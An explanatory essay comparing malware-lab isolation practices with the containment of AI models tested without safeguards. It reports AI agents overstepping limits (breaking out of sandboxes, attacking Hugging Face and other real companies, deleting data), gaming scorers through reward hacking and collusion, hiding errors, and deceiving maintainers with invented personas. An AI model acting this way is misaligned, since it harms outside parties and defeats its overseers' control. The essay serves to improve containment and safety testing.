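# What Malware Labs Teach About Containing AI Models Tested Without Safeguards

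## What is being compared, and why?

Malware analysis is the study of what malicious software does to the computer it infects, how it spreads, and how it communicates with whoever sent it. Analysts have done this work for about four decades, and much of it involves deliberately running the dangerous program on a machine set aside for that purpose. AI companies and government institutes have recently taken up a similar practice. They run a model with some or all of its safeguards switched off, usually before release, to measure what it can do. In 2026, several models being tested this way got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. These incidents are the practical reason for looking at how malware labs contain dangerous code.

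### Reading malware and running it

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, without anyone having to open a file. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Some malware does both, such as WannaCry in 2017. For a lab, a worm is probably worse to let escape, because one escaped copy makes more copies and nobody can retrieve them.

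Static analysis means examining a sample, a copy of the malware kept for study, without running it. The analyst looks at the sample's properties (size, embedded text, the system functions it uses) and may then use a disassembler, a tool that converts machine code back into readable instructions. This stage carries little risk. According to a handbook from the technical publisher Packt, static work needs a lab only in case the analyst runs the sample by accident. Course slides from the University of the Pacific (2022) describe a simple way to prevent even that, which is to examine Windows malware on a Linux machine, where it will not run.

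Dynamic analysis means running (or "detonating") the sample and recording which files it changes, which processes it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. Analysts usually do this in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which they can reset to a clean state. In practice, they alternate between reading the sample and running it. *Open source malware lab* (2017), a paper for the Virus Bulletin conference, divides malware analysis into fully automated analysis, analysis of static properties, interactive behavioural analysis and manual code reversing.

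Reading a malware sample's code is much safer than running it, but analysts still run samples, partly because malware authors make the code hard to read. Many samples are packed, meaning that most of the program is compressed or encrypted and unpacks itself in memory only when it starts. A patient analyst can sometimes unpack the code by hand. But some samples do little more than contact a server and download a second program, whose code isn't in the original file. Others wait for instructions from an operator, so their behavior depends on what they receive over the network. To observe such behavior, the analyst has to run the sample and give it something to connect to.

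Researchers learn what an AI model can do almost entirely by running it rather than by inspecting it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have some useful methods for examining a model's internals, but nobody can yet tell from the weights whether the model could break into a server. To find out, they have to give the model a server and see whether it can break in.

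### What protects a released model

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts when a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to it, repeating this until the task is done. Developers put protections at several points in this loop.

One safeguard is built into the model through refusal training, in which the developer trains it to turn down harmful requests. This stops most such requests, but not all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test using 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to write malware. Anthropic put each request to Mythos 5.1 ten times in a coding tool, without the extra safeguards of a public release. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so roughly one attempt in ten got past the training.

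The other protections surround the model. A system prompt is standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its consumer app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited uses. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking work in two stages. First, a small probe examines the numbers the model computes internally and flags anything that seems to concern cybersecurity. A second language model then assesses the flagged traffic, and its verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. In monitoring, people or programs review the record of a model's reasoning and actions, either live or afterwards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal use in which the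 model can operate tools, and the monitors page a human who can stop the work.

Since most of these layers are outside the weights, a company can sell one model with two levels of protection. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with strict classifiers for biology and hacking, while vetted organisations can get Mythos, with looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Anyone who stole the weights would face only the refusal training, which they could try to train away.

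### Three unsafe variants

Testers remove these layers in different combinations, and the results are dangerous for different reasons.

The mildest variant keeps its safety training and lacks only the external safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models that had their normal safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. They were given capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Claude was told that everything around it was a simulation, but in these runs it reached the real systems of three organisations. A model that would decline to attack a real company can still attack one if it mistakes the company for part of an exercise, so safety training is a poor substitute for a sealed environment.

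A helpful-only model also lacks most or all of the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run a political influence campaign. The company built a simulated set of social media platforms, with account bans and rate limits, and directed the model to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The aim was to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Over eight attempts at the hardest level, the median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained versions refused to take part, so only the helpful-only version could be scored. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and Claude played the people on the simulated platforms.

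Researchers have trained other models to misbehave. With these, the worry is more about what the model will do unasked than what it will agree to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises work in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on, to see what habits it would pick up. They then tested it in scenarios where another language model made up the result of every command.

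The labels are imprecise. Anthropic's system card describes the helpful-only version in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having reduced harmlessness training, and testers found that it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. The same document describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, although that model refused nine in ten malicious coding requests. OpenAI (2026), reporting on the July test in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals" and running without the production classifiers. Those models fall somewhere between a model with its training intact and a helpful-only one, but the phrase doesn't show where. Anyone planning containment needs to know which layers are missing, and "safeguards off" doesn't specify that.

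### Why testers take the safeguards off

The purpose of testing a model without safeguards is to measure what it can do, rather than what it will do for an ordinary user. In an August account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) said that testing with lowered safeguards measures "underlying capability" and that the results do not describe how the public versions behave. One of those partners, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had disabled the hacking classifiers for the same reason.

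Leaving the safeguards on would spoil the measurement, sometimes completely. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8 and didn't show what Fable itself could do. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from known flaws in the Firefox browser. Refusals also distort results, but less visibly, because a low score from a model that declines half the steps in a biology task looks the same as a low score from one that can't do them. For that reason, Anthropic took several of its biology results from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

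Companies test their models both with and without safeguards, and both measurements are worth having. Testing the version the public will get matters because that version can hurt the public. The case for also measuring capability with the safeguards off seems hard to rebut. The protected version is only as safe as its protections, and Anthropic describes defeating its hacking safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. Some customers get a version with looser safeguards by design. Developers also need the unprotected measurement to decide how much protection to build. OpenAI strengthened its controls once it determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, at which its rules require safeguards even for use inside the company.

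Testing a model without safeguards removes protections that might have stopped an accident. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents, and that testing without them "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." As with opening an unknown malware sample, the tester has to choose the containment before the test shows how strong it needed to be.

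Testers can remove the safeguards against misuse and still supervise the model. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but a program that detects attempts to leave the test environment would have little effect on the score. Anthropic built such a program after the July incidents. It blocks the attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Escape of weights and escape of actions

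When people say a model has escaped, they may mean one of two things. The first is that a copy of the weights has left the developer's control. The weights are one or more files, and developers save many copies during training, called checkpoints. Anyone who obtains a copy and has the hardware can run the model for any purpose and for as long as they like. The second is that the weights have stayed where they are, but the running model has sent commands to a machine it was never meant to access.

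In a typical test, the model runs on the developer's servers, while its commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains the practice targets. Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow rules that, by default, allow the sandbox only one outside connection, to the interface through which it exchanges messages with the model. Unlike a malware sandbox, which holds the sample itself, this kind of sandbox doesn't hold the model's weights, so a hole in it exposes other people's computers first. In all three of Anthropic's incidents, Claude acted on outside systems but did not copy itself out.

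Stored models and running models need different protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and the sandboxing of training and evaluations as separate measures. Encryption and strict limits on file access protect a stored checkpoint, but they don't contain a running model that has found an open network connection. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. Those steps made it less likely that someone would later run or steal the prototype, but they could not undo anything it had already done on other people's systems.

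A model's weights correspond to a stored malware sample. Both are inert until someone runs them, and both raise questions of custody, such as who has a copy, whether it is encrypted, and who may take it out. A running model's actions correspond to a live infection, where the main concerns are how far it can reach and how quickly someone notices. For a worm, the two kinds of escape are the same, because every machine it infects receives a complete copy of the program. A model that hacks into a distant server does not copy itself there by doing so. It would spread as a worm does only if it also copied its weights to outside hardware and started them running. Until then, its developer can cut it off by ending the run, although any files it has planted and passwords it has collected stay where it put them.

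## What happened when models were tested with safeguards off in 2026?

The 2026 incidents fall into three types, based on how the models reached the internet. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI labs, used test machines that were supposed to be offline but had a working internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its models internet access.

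Each type of case lacked a different control. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier. Irregular could probably have avoided its cases by checking before each test that the machines really were offline. AISI had decided against a barrier, so it needed a limit on which outside systems the models could access.

### Isolation broken: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. OpenAI ran many copies of the models at once. Each copy, or agent, had its own task and sandbox.

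The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents doing this work need to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package service that downloaded programs from public registries and passed them on. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it chose this design partly to reduce direct contact with the outside. But the service was online, and many sandboxes shared it. An agent that took control of the service would also gain its internet connection.

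Agents in training runs had already reached the internet through a flaw in the package service by May 26. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service, and their heavy use crashed it on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. Staff had known about some of this activity since an alert on June 27, but had let the run continue.

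On July 8, agents reached the internet again, this time through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. The next day, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went out through the package service instead. The weak point was the exception OpenAI had made to let agents install software.

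Once online, agents found access credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents expected it to hold material about their test. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of the systems that serve its users. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. They got from the first of these processes to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the product.

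Other organisations suffered less. The agents used a customer's account on another company's platform to store stolen credentials and attack files. They also took over a rented computing environment at Modal, a cloud company, but did not breach Modal's own platform. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and opened public entry points that may have exposed some internal machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

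Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led staff back to an ExploitGym run. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored externally. OpenAI sent the credentials to Hugging Face on July 20, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. This linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents, twelve days after they had first got online and a week after the main attack had ended. OpenAI published the incident on July 21. According to Fortune (2026), one of the main points of the later technical report was that OpenAI hadn't known its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

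Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on July 8. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack. In a shorter post with the same title and findings, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

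The investigators and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents expected to find models, datasets and solutions there that would help with their tasks. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of these agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

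METR's evidence on behaviour is fairly strong, since METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. The investigation's scope did not include the extent of the damage or how well OpenAI's safeguards performed. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the damage and on a separate technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July.

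### Isolation never in place: the tests at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how well AI models can attack them, usually within two or three days and before the models go on sale. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used its tests, and models from all four companies attacked real systems during them. None of the models had to break out of the test environment. According to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a misunderstanding had left the environment online and the models had not escaped.

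Several of the cases came from one test scenario. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the test measured whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and didn't notice that a real, little-known website used the same name. The instructions gave the model the addresses of the simulated target, and it stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it targeted the real website.

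Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Labs run so many of these tests that even a rate this low produces real victims. The incidents were also hard to spot, because they were rare and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that are supposed to be there.

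It is not entirely clear who was responsible for the open connection. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the labs and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that Irregular's tests typically had internet access. If the source is right, a technical check would have caught the open connection only after someone had written down that it should be closed. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

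#### Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents across seven runs. The earliest, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target in four runs. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. In a September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account did not mention the deletions, which make the incident considerably worse because the company lost data as well as having it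 copied.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed people it had not set out to attack. During its test it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The company had, in effect, run live malware without enough isolation, and the model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter the company's database.

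In the fourth incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, then scanned roughly 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three of the four incidents, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the three organisations involved. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts that also came from machines with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

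#### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 of an incident in the same testing environment. A model had attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target and had operated the site with credentials it found. OpenAI said on August 4 that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed its case on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown vulnerability in July. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), citing the news site The Information, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released the month before. Meta said only that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability at another company,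 much as other labs' models had. Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it was still investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts.

Google's Gemini got into the protected systems of three companies in May. Irregular says it notified the labs concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions.

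Google's reasons for keeping quiet are not very convincing. The damage stayed small partly because the model stopped on its own, and a tester can't count on that. When Anthropic reran its research model from points in the incident where it had stopped by itself, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic has also moved away from Google's position. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

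The total number of victims is uncertain. Irregular says models from several of its customers attacked the same real website, so adding up the companies in each lab's disclosure would probably count that one more than once. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario and says the later disclosures aren't materially separate from the first. That explanation fits the cases with the duplicated name but not all of Anthropic's, because Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The cases at Irregular do have an open internet connection in common.

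### Access granted on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can practise attacks. The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers.

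Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The rate for Mythos 5 is thousands of times higher than Irregular's estimate for its own tests, although the two aren't strictly comparable. The tasks were different, and AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent pursuing one plan.

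That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people, used them to vouch for the code and sent harmful files to real maintainers. One maintainer recognised the problem and refused the change. A suspicious member of the public rightly opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had contacted that server.

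AISI's security team discovered the activity on the morning of July 28, when its monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then, the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases a vigilant person, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

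Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on the agents, but found the outcome entirely unsurprising given that choice. In hindsight that seems right. AISI replies that such settings were common practice, and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests, so it could have restricted these agents too, but it had exempted hacking tests, the most dangerous work, from those controls.

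### Did the models still have their safety training?

Which safeguards were missing affects how much of the behaviour one should blame on their removal. This is clearest for Anthropic's first three incidents, because the company said in its July report that those models kept their safety training and lacked only the outer safeguards. It said this before it found the January incident, which involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has confirmed that the hacking safeguards of its released models were absent in that case.

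AISI's models probably had their alignment training too. The institute says it hadn't seen a need to forbid certain uses of the internet for models "with alignment training", which implies it believed these models had it.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its technical report says that both models lacked the hacking safeguards of the public versions, the system prompts and an automatic review of actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol ran with "reduced safeguards". This description and the reduced refusals mentioned in OpenAI's July announcement suggest that the company had weakened the models' tendency to refuse as well as removing the outer layers. Willison suspected a further cause, that the prototype was still in training and hadn't yet learned restraint, which developers usually add late. His guess fits the events of May, which happened in training, better than the July break-in, which happened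 during evaluations.

OpenAI says only that its model in the Irregular case ran in a reduced-safeguard configuration. The statements from Meta and Google quoted by reporters cover the open connection and its consequences but not the models' training. The best-documented cases are therefore those in which the training was intact, and it did not prevent the attacks. It may have shortened one of them, since Anthropic's research model stopped on its own, but the reruns make that doubtful.

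### Incidents outside the hacking tests

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on September 16 that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases and was introducing an internal process for reporting such problems. The cases involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. At least some of them came from training rather than from tests of hacking ability.

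Outsiders discovered some of the other cases. In September, independent researchers found that OpenAI agents working on web research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. OpenAI had given these agents controlled access to the web, so their access was intentional, as in AISI's case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found hundreds of thousands of data queries, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and edits by OpenAI agents that apparently began on May 12. Some of the same researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

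Willison's list also includes a breach of Medicare by OpenAI's models. The company's chief strategy officer said it had since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in ways it shouldn't. In October, *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them.

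## How much isolation does a dangerous program need?

Malware labs, like AI testers, have to decide how much to isolate the programs they test. They can choose from roughly four arrangements, each more expensive or less convenient than the last. The right choice depends partly on whether the program damages files, like ransomware, or spreads to other machines, like a worm.

### Four levels of isolation

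The cheapest arrangement is a single virtual machine on the analyst's own computer. Virtualisation software often links this simulated computer (the guest) to the real one through shared folders and a network connection, which the analyst has to switch off. If a folder is still shared, ransomware in the guest can encrypt the analyst's real files in it. Otherwise, it can encrypt only the guest's disk, which the analyst restores from a snapshot, a saved copy of the clean machine. *Malware Analysis* (Sanabria, 2007), a guide to designing labs, estimated that restoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A worm in the same guest can't spread without a network, so the analyst is safe but learns little about how it travels.

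Studying a worm takes several machines, so the next step up is a private virtual network of guests for it to infect. "Host-only" networking, a common default, keeps the guests off the internet but gives the host an address on their network. The worm can then attack the host, and if it infects the host, it could move on to the office network. The analyst can close that route by creating a separate virtual network that the host doesn't join. Sanabria cut the host off from the guests' network in every example lab, and advised cutting it off from all other networks too. A network of guests also helps in studying ransomware, because the analyst can put bait files on a shared drive and see whether the program encrypts them.

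Both arrangements rely on the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. If the hypervisor has a flaw, a sample may reach the host however carefully the analyst chose the settings. Dedicated physical machines wired only to one another don't rely on a hypervisor. A worm or ransomware can still spread to all of them, but it can't reach a machine that anyone needs.

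Physical machines take longer to restore than virtual ones, about 30 minutes with backup software by Sanabria's estimate. They can also be harder to clean, because some malware writes itself into firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, and survives a disk wipe. A virtual machine has only simulated firmware, which the analyst can discard with the rest of the machine.

People can break the isolation of even a separate set of physical machines by plugging something into it, so the strictest arrangement controls the room as well as the wiring. Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden report in *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* that most antivirus organisations kept their test machines in a secured room with no outside network connection. Only trained and trusted people could enter, and storage media brought into the room could not leave, with some exceptions for exchanging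 samples between labs. The rule about media matters because a drive moved between two computers can carry malware from one to the other. Disconnecting the network would have been enough to contain WannaCry, which spread over networks, but other worms copy themselves onto any drive they find.

### Malware that crossed an air gap

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the malware copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected on both unclassified and classified systems. The military keeps its classified network separate from the internet, but people were still moving drives between the two. The Defense Department banned the drives in November 2008 and didn't relax the ban until 2010.

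Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, could spread on USB drives. The plant's control systems were not on the internet, and investigators generally believe the worm entered on a drive or a contractor's laptop. It later turned up on computers in many other countries.

In these cases malware got into a protected network, whereas a malware lab has to stop it from getting out. Both sites had separated their networks but did not fully control what people carried across the gap, and a lab needs that same control. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* still lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the kinds of attack that AI developers have to plan for.

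### How far to trust the hypervisor

Researchers found several serious hypervisor flaws in the autumn of 2026. One let a guest read its host's memory in the live sandboxes of the cloud company Vercel, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Researchers managed to run commands on the host only in lab tests. In November, researchers working from inside a guest read 127 GB of a host's memory at DigitalOcean, another cloud company. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) says the flaw affects AMD machines with nested virtualisation, a feature that lets guests run their own virtual machines. A lab that doesn't need the feature can turn it off.

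Reading a host's memory is less serious than taking over the host, but that memory can hold passwords and encryption keys. The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026) reports that two flaws in Xen, another hypervisor, let a malicious guest change as well as read the memory of other guests, including the privileged guest that manages the whole machine. Patches are available.

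Attackers also use such flaws in practice. In 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, warned that attackers were already exploiting three flaws that let them escape from a guest. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Huntress saw intruders try to use them in December 2025, in an attack that probably involved ransomware. IMDA's *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, describes a February 2026 case in which spies used what were probably the same flaws to get from a telecommunications provider's web server to the host beneath it.

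In both attacks, human intruders brought a special tool, so neither shows that ordinary ransomware samples often escape. For most samples, a patched virtual machine on a host with no other network connections is probably enough. That setup is weaker for testing whether a model can find new software flaws, because the model could find one in the hypervisor. One of OpenAI's agents took over its virtual machine in July.

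### The DETER plan

DETER, which the US government began funding in 2003, was a shared cluster of computers on which researchers could run security experiments over the internet. By 2007, its worm experiments had mostly used simulated worms, which imitated the spreading without infecting anything. Running real malware meant disconnecting the whole testbed from the internet and involving its staff at every stage. That year, Ostrenga and colleagues proposed a way for researchers to run some real malware remotely. This required isolation less strict than full disconnection, so they had to decide which malware it would be good enough for.

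They sorted malware into classes loosely modelled on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for labs that handle infectious agents.

| Class | Malware | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same as it spreads, and scanners recognise it | Full support |
| 2 | Changes its outer form, but scanners recognise the decrypted core | Full support |
| 3A | Rewrites itself so that some forms match no known pattern | Case by case, with extra restrictions |
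| 3B | Infects firmware or other storage outside the main disk | Case by case, with extra restrictions |
| 4 | Unknown, including samples newly found in circulation | Complete isolation, as before |

The plan fully supported only classes 1 and 2 because researchers had to get their results out. A log file from an experiment might contain a copy of the malware, so an antivirus scanner would have to check and clean everything before release. Such scanners rely largely on signatures, which are patterns taken from malware that someone has already analysed. Ostrenga and colleagues thought that, without a known signature, it would be very difficult to automate the release of results and still be sure of containment. Staff would also scan each sample before the experiment and cancel the experiment if the scanner didn't recognise the sample.

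The classes therefore depend more on how well defenders know a program than on how much harm it does. On the day it appeared, WannaCry would have been in class 4. Once antivirus companies had a signature for it, it would probably have moved to class 1, although it could encrypt files just as well as before. Ebola stays at the same biosafety level even when labs learn to recognise it. The DETER scheme still made sense because the scanner checked what left the testbed. Its designers called the classes tentative and expected experts to disagree about particular samples.

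The order of the steps leading up to release is probably more useful to AI labs than the classes are:

1. **Configure.** The researcher builds the experiment and tests it without any malware. It has its own copies of the testbed's control servers, so it doesn't need the real ones.
2. **Seal.** The testbed puts a firewall around the experiment. Only a remote-screen session can cross it, with the picture going out and keystrokes and mouse movements coming in. A program on the firewall inspects both.
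3. **Unlock.** A control server outside the firewall turns on the drive that holds the malware, or signals the storage machine to decrypt it.
4. **Run.** The researcher releases the malware and watches it through the remote screen.

A server outside the experiment gives the researcher access to the malware only after containment is "established and verified", so the researcher can't skip that step and the malware can't switch off the record that containment is in place. If something leaks anyway, staff or the researcher can press a "panic button" on the testbed's website to disconnect the experiment from everything else.

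Ostrenga and colleagues had not yet built this design or had a team attack it, so their plan is not evidence of how well it would have worked. They did report from experience that DETER had lost containment only when people changed the testbed's own control software, for example to add a feature. They concluded that staff must keep that software stable while malware is running.

AI labs could copy the order of steps without knowing what the model can do. The lab would keep the password for the model's interface outside the sandbox and release it only after a separate program had confirmed that the sandbox was sealed. This rule could have stopped the tests at Irregular from starting while the machines were online.

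### Grading the isolation and grading the model

AISI already grades isolation for AI tests on three separate scales. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, distinguishes limits on the tools a model can use, barriers between the sandbox and its host, and limits on network access. It offers containers, which are lighter than virtual machines but share the host's operating system, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Separate scales suit AI tests better than a single one because a sandbox can keep agents out of the tester's other systems and still give them internet access, as AISI's did in July 2026.

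Cutting off the network also doesn't stop a model from learning about its surroundings. In another experiment, AISI blocked an agent called OpenClaw from all outside networks, apart from internal relays to language models, and told it to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute and the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. It learned some of this from the names of internal addresses and security certificates. Testers can remove such details from a sandbox, much as a malware analyst keeps real files out of a guest virtual machine.

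AI companies' safety frameworks mostly base precautions on what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies commit to protecting a model's weights better and restricting its use as it approaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating such thresholds for hacking can be hard.

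Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, as DETER's designers had done with their classes. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on biological risks, reports that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The model had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns helping experts and creating novel weapons.

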